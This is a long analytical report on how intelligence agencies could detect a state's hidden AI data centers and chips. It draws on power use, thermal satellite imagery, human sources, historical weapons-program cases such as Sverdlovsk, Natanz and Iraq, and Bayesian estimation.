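Grid data can miss a site that generates its own electricity. xAI is running 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. But generators need fuel and also produce heat. If they turn 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, a 100 MW site burns fuel at a rate of 250 MW and releases nearly all of that as heat. If it ran on diesel, it would need about 600,000 liters a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks.

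Gas from a pipeline doesn't have to be delivered by truck, and a nuclear reactor can run for years without new fuel. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over many sites, though not easily.

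### The Sverdlovsk photograph

The best-documented precedent for this kind of work is a CIA effort in the 1950s to find out how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants were using. The Soviet Union enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through many porous barriers in series and uses enormous amounts of power. A given plant's output is proportional to the power it uses.

Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves made the estimate. Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. In the July 1958 issue of the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*, he found a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid in Sverdlovsk. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph showed only part of the diagram.

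Reeves started with a very long panel in one corner. He recognized it as the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its line connections. According to published reports, two lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the south. He used this to name several more panels. Two of them seemed to show eight and five generators, the same numbers a British delegation had reported after visiting two power stations in 1957.

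The picture did not show the lines to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station existed only to supply nuclear sites.

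Reeves counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs among his sources. Lowenhaupt thought this count might be low. In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He estimated 150 MW for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, plus or minus 30 percent.

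That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. Analysts who studied the images in detail found that Reeves's estimate was only about 10 percent too high, which implies a true figure near 910 MW, within his stated range. Their figure was also an estimate, since the CIA had no meter readings. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the flight couldn't test the estimate for the reactor.

Reeves had some advantages that an analyst looking for AI chips may lack. He already knew where the nuclear sites were, and the enrichment plant used a huge amount of electricity. The CIA's 1961 study *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant took around 15 percent of it. A data center drawing 150 MW would have taken about 2 percent.

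Even with a good power estimate, the CIA couldn't tell how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. Bukharin found in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the diffusion plants, but was very unsure how efficiently they used it. It also missed the switch to centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less power. In a 1964 estimate, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, but that year the Soviet Union completed an industrial centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, where a pilot plant had been running since 1957. An analyst who knows how much power a data center uses, but not which chips it runs, has similar trouble estimating its computing capacity.

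### Thermal infrared satellites

Thermal infrared sensors measure how warm a surface is. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the heat is hard to mask. But free satellite data is too coarse for most sites. The MODIS sensor covers a location about once a day, but at a resolution of 250 to 1,000 meters, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). A Landsat satellite records surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat.

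A coarse pixel averages hot equipment with everything around it. Suppose a site's cooling units cover 400 square meters and are 15°C warmer than their surroundings. They would warm a 100-meter pixel by 0.6°C, which is easy to confuse with the difference between a dark roof and a pale one. In a 1,000-meter pixel, the effect would be 0.006°C. The best commercial thermal satellite has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same units would fill about 33 of its pixels at nearly their full temperature.

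Clouds reduce the number of useful images because the sensor measures the cloud tops instead of the ground. They cover about 67 percent of the Earth's surface at any time, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). If they block that share of a Landsat satellite's 23 passes a year, analysts get seven or eight clear images. Thin clouds and cloud shadows can also make a site look cooler than it is.

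The main published example of high-resolution thermal imaging at a data center comes from SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images. In December 2025 it released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image showed heat from rooftop chillers and transformers, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu said it revealed which substations and cooling systems were under load. But one image of a well-known site isn't enough to estimate how often analysts would miss an unknown data center or flag the wrong building.

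HotSat-1, the satellite that took the picture, had already stopped working because its camera failed, Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports. SatVu launched its replacement on March 30, 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that in May the company released images that it said showed reduced operations at India's Jamnagar refinery. Thermal images may therefore be most useful for telling whether a known site is running. According to eoPortal, SatVu plans seven satellites that could together measure any building several times a day, but one satellite can't do that. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study still listed thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

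Temperature is also a poor measure of megawatts. Cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, so their surfaces can stay fairly cool. Heat that goes into a lake or river spreads out. Bukharin found that in 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the science director of the Soviet atomic project, urged planners to move the first Soviet plutonium complex to a lake because he worried that steam from cooling towers would give away the original site.

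Thermal cameras give much more detail from close up. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* used drone footage to show that xAI's turbines in Southaven were running. Intelligence agencies can rarely fly a drone that close to a suspected site in another country.

### Factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers

Many legitimate sites use as much power as a covert AI project would. An aluminum smelter needs around 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per ton, so one that makes 500,000 tons a year draws about 800 MW around the clock. At Colossus 2's efficiency and a PUE of 1.4, that much power could supply 670,000 H100e. Reeves faced the same problem, since one of the large power stations in the Urals mainly served an aluminum plant. Analysts can check whether a smelter ships as much metal as its power use implies.

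Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because, like AI data centers, they turn electricity into computation and heat and ship no physical goods. The 137 known mines in the United States have a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, more than half the total facility power of the 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's inventory.

Ordinary data centers are the most common false alarm. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and the number has certainly grown since. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, according to a Goldman Sachs figure that Scher and Thiergart cite.

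Suppose five secret AI sites are hidden among ordinary data centers, and power data identifies every data center above 10 MW. For even half of the remaining suspects to be secret AI sites, analysts would have to correctly rule out all but five of the ordinary ones. That is 98.5 percent of them if there are 335, and 99.6 percent if there are 1,325. Such a wide range in the estimated number of ordinary sites is also a problem in itself, because nobody can notice an extra data center without a reliable list of the others.

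Electricity use is an even weaker signal for sites below 10 MW. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart consider that too little for power to be a useful clue. An operator could still reach 100,000 H100s by spreading them across twenty clusters of this size.

### More computing from each watt

Chips keep getting more efficient, so the power needed for a fixed computing capacity falls each year. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Scher and Thiergart cite about 1.6-fold a year for chips. From H100 servers to Colossus 2, IT power per H100e fell from 1.27 to 0.85 kW in about two years, a slower improvement of roughly 1.2-fold a year.

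The table shows the IT power that 100,000 H100e would need at each rate, starting with H100s.

| Years after the H100 | 1.2-fold a year (MW) | 1.34-fold a year (MW) | 1.6-fold a year (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| 1 | 106 | 95 | 80 |
| 3 | 74 | 53 | 31 |
| 5 | 51 | 29 | 12 |

At the fastest rate, the power needs of a project that once used as much as a small city would fall close to the 10 MW threshold within five years. But this requires new chips, and a state that hid 100,000 H100s in 2024 would still need 127 MW to run them all in 2029. Chinese chips also need more power to begin with. At Horinger's ratio, 100,000 H100e need 210 MW, and if efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, it would take almost two years to bring that down to what H100s need.

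## Human sources, intercepts and the record on secret weapons programs

Satellite images and power data can show that a building is full of computers and roughly how many it holds, but not who owns them, what they are for or whether anyone meant to hide them. To learn that, agencies need to hear from people who know the project or obtain its messages, payment records and purchase orders.

### What each source can reveal

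A recruited agent stays inside an organization and secretly reports to a foreign agency. A defector leaves the country and describes the work. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, for example to a regulator or a journalist. Any of them can explain what a project is for. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than a year states could have human intelligence ready to help check compliance with an AI agreement.

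*Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. According to the article, AI will make technical collection cheap but will also produce a flood of disinformation and noise. If so, agencies will find it harder to trust a leaked document than a person they can question.

Intercepted messages can show what managers intend, but the chips' traffic is a poor target. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that chips in a training run exchange data over the site's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. The traffic that leaves the site is modest and irregular. A run spread over several sites would have to send more data between them.

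Bank records can identify who owns the chips. At $25,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, a sum that is hard to move through commercial banks unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. But a government can avoid foreign banks if it buys chips at home with money from a secret budget.

Equipment orders can reveal a purpose when the buyer's explanation doesn't fit the other evidence. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to an IAEA report cited by Baker, the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Baker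 argues that making states declare their activities is useful even when they lie, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove.

Discovering one supplier can also expose several customers. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities acted on American and British intelligence and diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had also supplied Iran and North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later.

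### Who has to know

Builders know where a data center is and how much power and cooling it has. Suppliers know what the buyer ordered, operators know which chips are inside, and researchers know what the chips are doing. Many of these people could work on a covert project without realizing it. A builder who thinks the site is an ordinary data center would see no reason to report it, but an agency could still learn a lot by questioning the builder.

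AI projects can involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out suppliers and data center builders, and Stargate Abilene alone needed thousands of them. But the companies had no reason to keep their teams small, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could limit a covert project to a few people whom it vets and watches.

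Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But Baker and colleagues expect that an underground or disguised data center would need more accomplices than an ordinary one of the same size.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project might then need chips but hardly any researchers. Baker and colleagues think such a project would still involve some people, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

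### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a project has N insiders, and each has the same chance p of exposing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that somebody exposes it within t years is:

Chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The term 1 − p is the chance that one insider keeps the secret for one year. The project stays secret only if all N insiders keep it in each of the t years. With p at 0.1 percent, 1,000 insiders have a 63 percent chance of exposing the project within one year and 95 percent within three. With 200 insiders, the one-year chance is 18 percent.

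The 0.1 percent is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p for a similar model from three real secrets: the PRISM surveillance program at the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates range from about 0.0004 to 0.025 percent a year, all well below 0.1 percent.

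| Annual chance per insider | 200 insiders, 1 year | 200 insiders, 3 years | 1,000 insiders, 1 year | 1,000 insiders, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (illustration) | 18% | 45% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.0245 percent (Grimes, highest) | 5% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| 0.0004 percent (Grimes, lowest) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Grimes's own formula gives lower results for large groups because it caps expected leaks at one a year. At 0.1 percent, it gives 1,000 insiders a 47 percent chance of exposing the project in one year, not 63 percent. It also gives a conspiracy of a million people a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year, which is hard to believe. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) later amended the formula for groups that grow or shrink, but kept this cap.

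### Why nobody knows p

The biggest difficulty is deciding who counts as an insider. For PRISM, Grimes used all 30,000 NSA employees, although far fewer probably knew about the program. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, which gives the 0.0245 percent in the table. If only the 28 hair analysts at the center of the scandal knew, the same method gives 0.44 percent, about 18 times as much. Grimes deliberately chose high counts to get a lower limit for p. But he could only use secrets that came out, which pushes his estimates up.

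Leaks also do not always expose a program. During the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The project employed up to about 130,000 people at a time, so 1,500 leaks in roughly two years works out to more than 0.5 percent per worker per year. Germany and Japan still did not discover how far the project had got, but the Soviet Union learned how the bomb worked from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The value of p therefore depends on who is trying to find out, and a secret can reach one rival government without becoming public.

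Insiders aren't independent either, since they answer to the same security officers and fear the same punishments. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 percent, because the state watches its staff closely, or 0.19 percent, because it doesn't. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance that 1,000 insiders expose the project within three years falls from 95 to 63 percent. If the state does watch closely, the chance is only 26 percent.

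The model also assumes that an insider who has kept quiet for years is as likely to talk as one who has just joined, a process Grimes calls "memoryless" in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Evidence on whistleblowers suggests otherwise. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers and found that at least 67 percent had first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. If insiders at a covert AI project behaved the same way, the risk of exposure would depend more on how many people joined each year than on how long the project lasted.

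### Tips that go nowhere

Even a truthful insider may not expose a project, because somebody has to receive the tip and believe it. If only one tip in ten succeeds, each insider's yearly chance of exposing the project (p) falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and 1,000 insiders together have about a 10 percent chance of exposing it in a year.

Whistleblowers have good reason to doubt that a tip will work. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 40 percent did not trust that anyone would act on their report, and employers or others retaliated against at least 57 percent. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organization, which in a covert state project would mean telling the people who were hiding it. The sample contains only successful tips, and 73 percent of the cases are American, so it is weak evidence of how often people speak up in a closed state.

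Agencies may struggle to find the true tips among the false ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. The other tips weren't all false, since the SEC pays only when a tip leads to a penalty. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or at least about 500 tips each per year.

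*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends the SEC's whistleblower rewards as a model. Each reward is worth 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, and the total paid since 2010 is more than $2 billion. Funding rewards from penalties works against companies, but a state that hid compute might never pay a fine, so another government would probably have to fund the reward.

A convincing lead can also turn out to be meaningless. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, the material the Manhattan Project was secretly enriching. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless.

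### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it described as a fuel production plant. Outside analysts then used commercial satellite images to identify it as a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges. American intelligence reportedly knew about the site before the group made it public.

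Builders had been at work in Natanz for about two years, but the program was much older. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had admitted developing centrifuges for 18 years. Inspectors had visited Iran's declared nuclear sites throughout that period but had missed a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium gas.

Agencies did better with Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that foreign agencies had found it. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none were running yet. The governments didn't publish their sources, so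 outsiders can't tell how much agents, intercepts or satellites contributed.

At Fordow, the agencies already suspected Iran and knew which organizations and suppliers to follow. They would not have that advantage with a first covert AI project, although the leading AI companies and chipmakers would be obvious places to look.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, with help from North Korea. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. Outer walls and a roof concealed the typical shape of a reactor building.

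In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building during construction and shared them with the United States. According to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed a reactor that closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it started operating. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

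Satellites had found the site, but only the photographs showed what it was. An undeclared data center in an old factory could be just as hard to identify from above, and a picture of its server racks would be much stronger evidence than another image of its roof.

When US officials published the evidence in 2008, they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but, even with the photographs, low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel. They still thought weapons were the reactor's most likely purpose, since it was poorly suited to research or power generation.

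### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The following year it began a huge secret expansion of its weapons program behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Estimates of the program's staff range from about 30,000 to 60,000.

Western governments had a major clue in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some leading American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Researchers confirmed the leak only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

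Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the program was. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Western agencies had suspected a program but badly underestimated its size.

This case is the strongest evidence against a high value of p. With 30,000 insiders and a p of 0.1 percent, the model predicts about 30 exposures a year, or 480 in the 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If the program had a 50 percent chance of staying secret for those 16 years, p was about 0.00014 percent, or one in 700,000, which is a third of Grimes's lowest estimate. Many of the staff probably knew only their own part of the work, so p would be higher for those who understood the program. However, few Soviet scientists could travel abroad, and a modern state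 hiding an AI project could restrict travel too.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Agencies have at different times badly underestimated and badly overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program until 1991. Inspectors had regularly visited the declared parts of Iraq's main nuclear research center while scientists in other buildings there worked on enriching uranium. Some of the most important evidence in 1991 came from a defector.

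In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. A presidential commission said in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

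Human sources, purchases and intercepts had all seemed to support the case:

| Evidence | What agencies concluded | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball | Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | He made the story up, as he admitted in 2011 |
| Orders for high-strength aluminum tubes | Iraq was building centrifuges | The tubes were for artillery rockets |
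| An order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions | Iraq was hiding chemical weapons | Iraq was trying to show that it had complied |

Iraq did buy the tubes, which could have been used for centrifuges or rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, correctly thought rockets were more likely, but the CIA's view prevailed. The intercepted order was also genuine, but a US military study of captured Iraqi records later found that analysts had misread it because Iraq had deceived them so often before.

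Agencies also had a truthful source whom they largely disregarded. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs before he defected in 1995. His defection led Iraq to hand over many documents about its past programs. He also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. American officials kept citing his defection as proof of Iraqi deception but rarely mentioned this part of his account.

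UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding the suspected weapons. Many officials took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things and did not lower their estimates. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI chips. If a country's chip balance left 100,000 H100e unaccounted for and inspectors found nothing, an analyst who already believed in a covert project could easily assume the inspectors had missed it.

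### How long secrets last

The cases differ widely in how long the secret lasted. The table gives the time until public exposure, except for al-Kibar and the Soviet program, where it gives the time until foreign agencies got the decisive evidence.

| Secret | Approximate period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow | 2006–2009 | 3 |
| Al-Kibar | 2001–2007 | 6 |
| Iraq's early enrichment work | 1982–1991 | 9 |
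| Soviet biological weapons expansion | 1973–1989 | 16 |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985–2002 | 17 |

Systematic data is scarce. Beri and Baker found that continuing wrongdoing had lasted a median of 3 years in the 19 cases with a known end date. The mean was about 7 years, because a few cases lasted much longer, including one of 38 years. Grimes's three secrets lasted 6, 6 and 25 years. Neither these figures nor those in the table can serve as an average for covert state projects. Beri and Baker's cases and Grimes's are mostly scandals at companies and public agencies, and the weapons programs in the table are famous cases rather than a random sample.

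All the figures also leave out secrets that nobody has discovered. A completed weapons program can come close to staying undiscovered, as South Africa's did. The country built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this only in 1993. Foreign agencies had suspected the program since the 1970s, but the rest of the world learned the number of bombs from South Africa's president.

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the strongest inspection systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were only a few attempts. If there were three, a system that catches half of all violations would have a one in eight chance of catching them all. Weaker inspection systems missed some programs, but Baker found that states abandoned these programs or other countries discovered them before they produced a weapon. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA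 has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### How far the cases apply to AI chips

Unlike computing, nuclear work leaves radioactive traces. Iran had renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop before IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. If a state moved its AI chips before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find only empty racks and an unusually large power supply. They would then need testimony, messages and purchase records to prove what the site had been for.

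Civilian demand for chips makes purchases harder to interpret. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) notes that China needs advanced chips for commercial, medical and other civilian work as well as for the military. Unlike centrifuge rotors, which few buyers have an innocent reason to order, AI servers have legitimate uses at thousands of companies. Analysts would therefore constantly face disputes like the one over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

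The supply chain for chips is much narrower. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for leading AI chips. A few well-placed sources or cooperative suppliers could therefore reveal a lot about new production. Foreign suppliers would know much less about chips that Huawei makes with Chinese memory, so agencies would need sources inside China. Agencies also can't use sales records to locate chips that changed hands several times before an agreement began.

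A covert AI project could finish before anyone detects it. Iran spent 17 years developing centrifuges before the world found out, and still had no bomb, but the covert training run described earlier takes only 90 days. A developer could complete a dozen such runs in three years, the median detection delay in Beri and Baker's sample. Detection methods may also be weak at first. Allison and Herzog found that the tools for detecting nuclear programs improved in bursts after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991.

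*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects, even though AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programs. That is plausible for a large project. At Grimes's highest estimate of p, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year, a project with 3,000 insiders would have a 52 percent chance of being exposed within a year. The chance would be only about 1 percent for a project with 50 trusted people running chips that the state already owned. Agencies might still find the smaller project by recruiting someone or breaking into its communications, but there is no good way to estimate how likely that is from the public record.

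## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Analysts can rarely tell from a chip balance, a satellite image or a tip alone whether a state is hiding AI chips. They have to combine such signals into a probability that hidden chips exist and a range for how many. No agency has published such an estimate for AI chips, so the public guidance comes from older intelligence work on wars and weapons.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

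Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. The prior is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the chance of seeing the evidence if a particular hypothesis is true. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the version that CIA analysts tested:

Revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

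The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick's example is a report that a country has moved troops to a border. If an analyst thinks such a report is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent) by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 4 (33 percent).

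Evidence with a ratio near 1 barely changes the estimate, even if it looks striking. Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical sensors may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction, so a new tunnel in a mining region is weak evidence of hidden chips. A chip balance can be uninformative too. With the error of ±300,000 H100e in the earlier example, a remainder of 100,000 is equally likely whether the state is hiding nothing or 200,000. A remainder of 300,000, just enough to raise the alarm, has a ratio of about 3.3 if the errors follow a bell curve, which would raise a prior of 20 percent to 45 percent.

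Finding nothing is evidence that no site exists only to the extent that the search would have found one if it did. If a search never gives false alarms, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is the chance of missing a site that exists. A search that would miss 98 sites in 100 lowers a prior of 20 percent to 19.7 percent, while one that would miss 10 in 100 lowers it to 2.4 percent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many officials gave almost no weight to hundreds of inspections that found nothing, which made sense only if they thought the inspectors would have found nothing even if Iraq had weapons.

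Some events influence a state's behavior instead of revealing it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick points out that an analyst applying the method mechanically would count the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, although Kennedy hoped they would keep the missiles away. A public threat to punish states that hide data centers would raise the same problem. Zlotnick suggests supposing that the odds were even before the event, estimating what they would be after it, and using that estimate as the likelihood ratio.

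### An illustrative example

Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site of 200,000 H100e. If the site exists, imagery has a 60 percent chance of finding it within two years, and chip accounting and human sources each have a 50 percent chance. These numbers are invented. Two years pass and none of the methods finds anything.

| Evidence | Chance of missing the site | Probability that the site exists |
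|---|---|---|
| Before the search | | 20% |
| Nothing in imagery | 0.4 | 9.1% |
| Nothing in chip accounting | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Nothing from human sources | 0.5 | 2.4% |

If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. If all three find nothing, the odds that the site exists fall from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of about 2.4 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a single deception effort defeats all three methods. The chance of missing the site becomes:

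0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The posterior then rises to about 6.5 percent, more than two and a half times its previous value. Part of the increase occurs because deception also makes each method less reliable on average. If each method kept its original overall chance of success, the posterior would still be 5.4 percent, so most of the increase comes from the methods failing together. If the site exists and the methods missed it, there is a 71 percent chance that deception is the reason.

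A shared failure also limits what more searching can achieve. A fourth method with a 0.5 chance of success would halve the 2.4 percent posterior if the methods were independent, but would only lower the 6.5 percent posterior to 5.7 percent if the same deception could defeat them all. No number of extra methods with that weakness could bring the posterior below 4.8 percent, whereas cutting the chance of successful deception from 20 to 10 percent would lower it to 4.5 percent without any extra methods.

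### Where the numbers come from

The answer also depends heavily on the prior, which no formula can supply.

| Prior | Posterior if methods fail independently | Posterior with a 20 percent chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 21.9% |

Two analysts who start with estimates of 5 and 50 percent will still disagree after the same two years in which the search finds nothing, but they can see that they disagree about the state's motives and not about the search. Critics of the method told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. Zlotnick replied that analysts disagree anyway, and that the disagreement is just harder to see when they use words. Zlotnick also cites research suggesting that people judge single pieces of evidence better than the whole body of it, which is a reason to combine the evidence arithmetically.

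The detection probabilities in the example are probably generous. Chip accounting would need an error of ±200,000 H100e to find 200,000 H100e half the time with no more than one false accusation in twenty. With the ±300,000 used earlier, it would succeed only 29 percent of the time. If 1,000 insiders know about the project, a human-source probability of 0.5 over two years requires each of them to have a 0.035 percent chance per year of exposing it. At the highest rate that Grimes estimated from real secrets, the probability is 0.39. With these two lower probabilities, the example's posterior is 4.2 percent if the methods are independent and 7.8 percent with the shared failure. Nobody has published a test of the 0.6 used for imagery.

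The CIA's experience with the method was mixed. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account by a CIA team that applied it to three problems, describes the results on the Middle East, the most complex of the three, as less satisfying than those on the other two. Zlotnick thought the early tests justified more testing, but noted that surprises are too rare to show quickly whether the method predicts them better. The same problem would apply to hidden AI sites.

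### How independent the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which they think could verify compliance by itself if fully built. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

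That claim is more convincing for declared data centers than for hidden ones. A power sensor and a whistleblower can both catch misuse at a known site, and they fail for different reasons. Sensors don't help at hidden sites, so the hardware layers there depend on chips or servers that block forbidden work, or on tracking chips from the factory onward. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips are only partly redundant, since somebody must first find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with human sources and satellite images. If a state had enough older chips, only the three layers that rely on people would remain.

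A state can weaken all three methods by limiting a covert project to a small, closely watched staff. National intelligence is less affected because an agency may intercept a message even if nobody talks. Other methods also share weaknesses.

| Methods | Shared weakness |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, thermal images, electricity data | Small sites give off little heat and use little power |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, recruited agents | A project may have few insiders, all under surveillance |
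| Locked chips, chip tracking | Neither covers chips made before the system began |
| Chip balances, smuggling estimates | Both depend on the same incomplete trade and court records |
| Tips, satellite images | Analysts often examine only the places that a tip points to |

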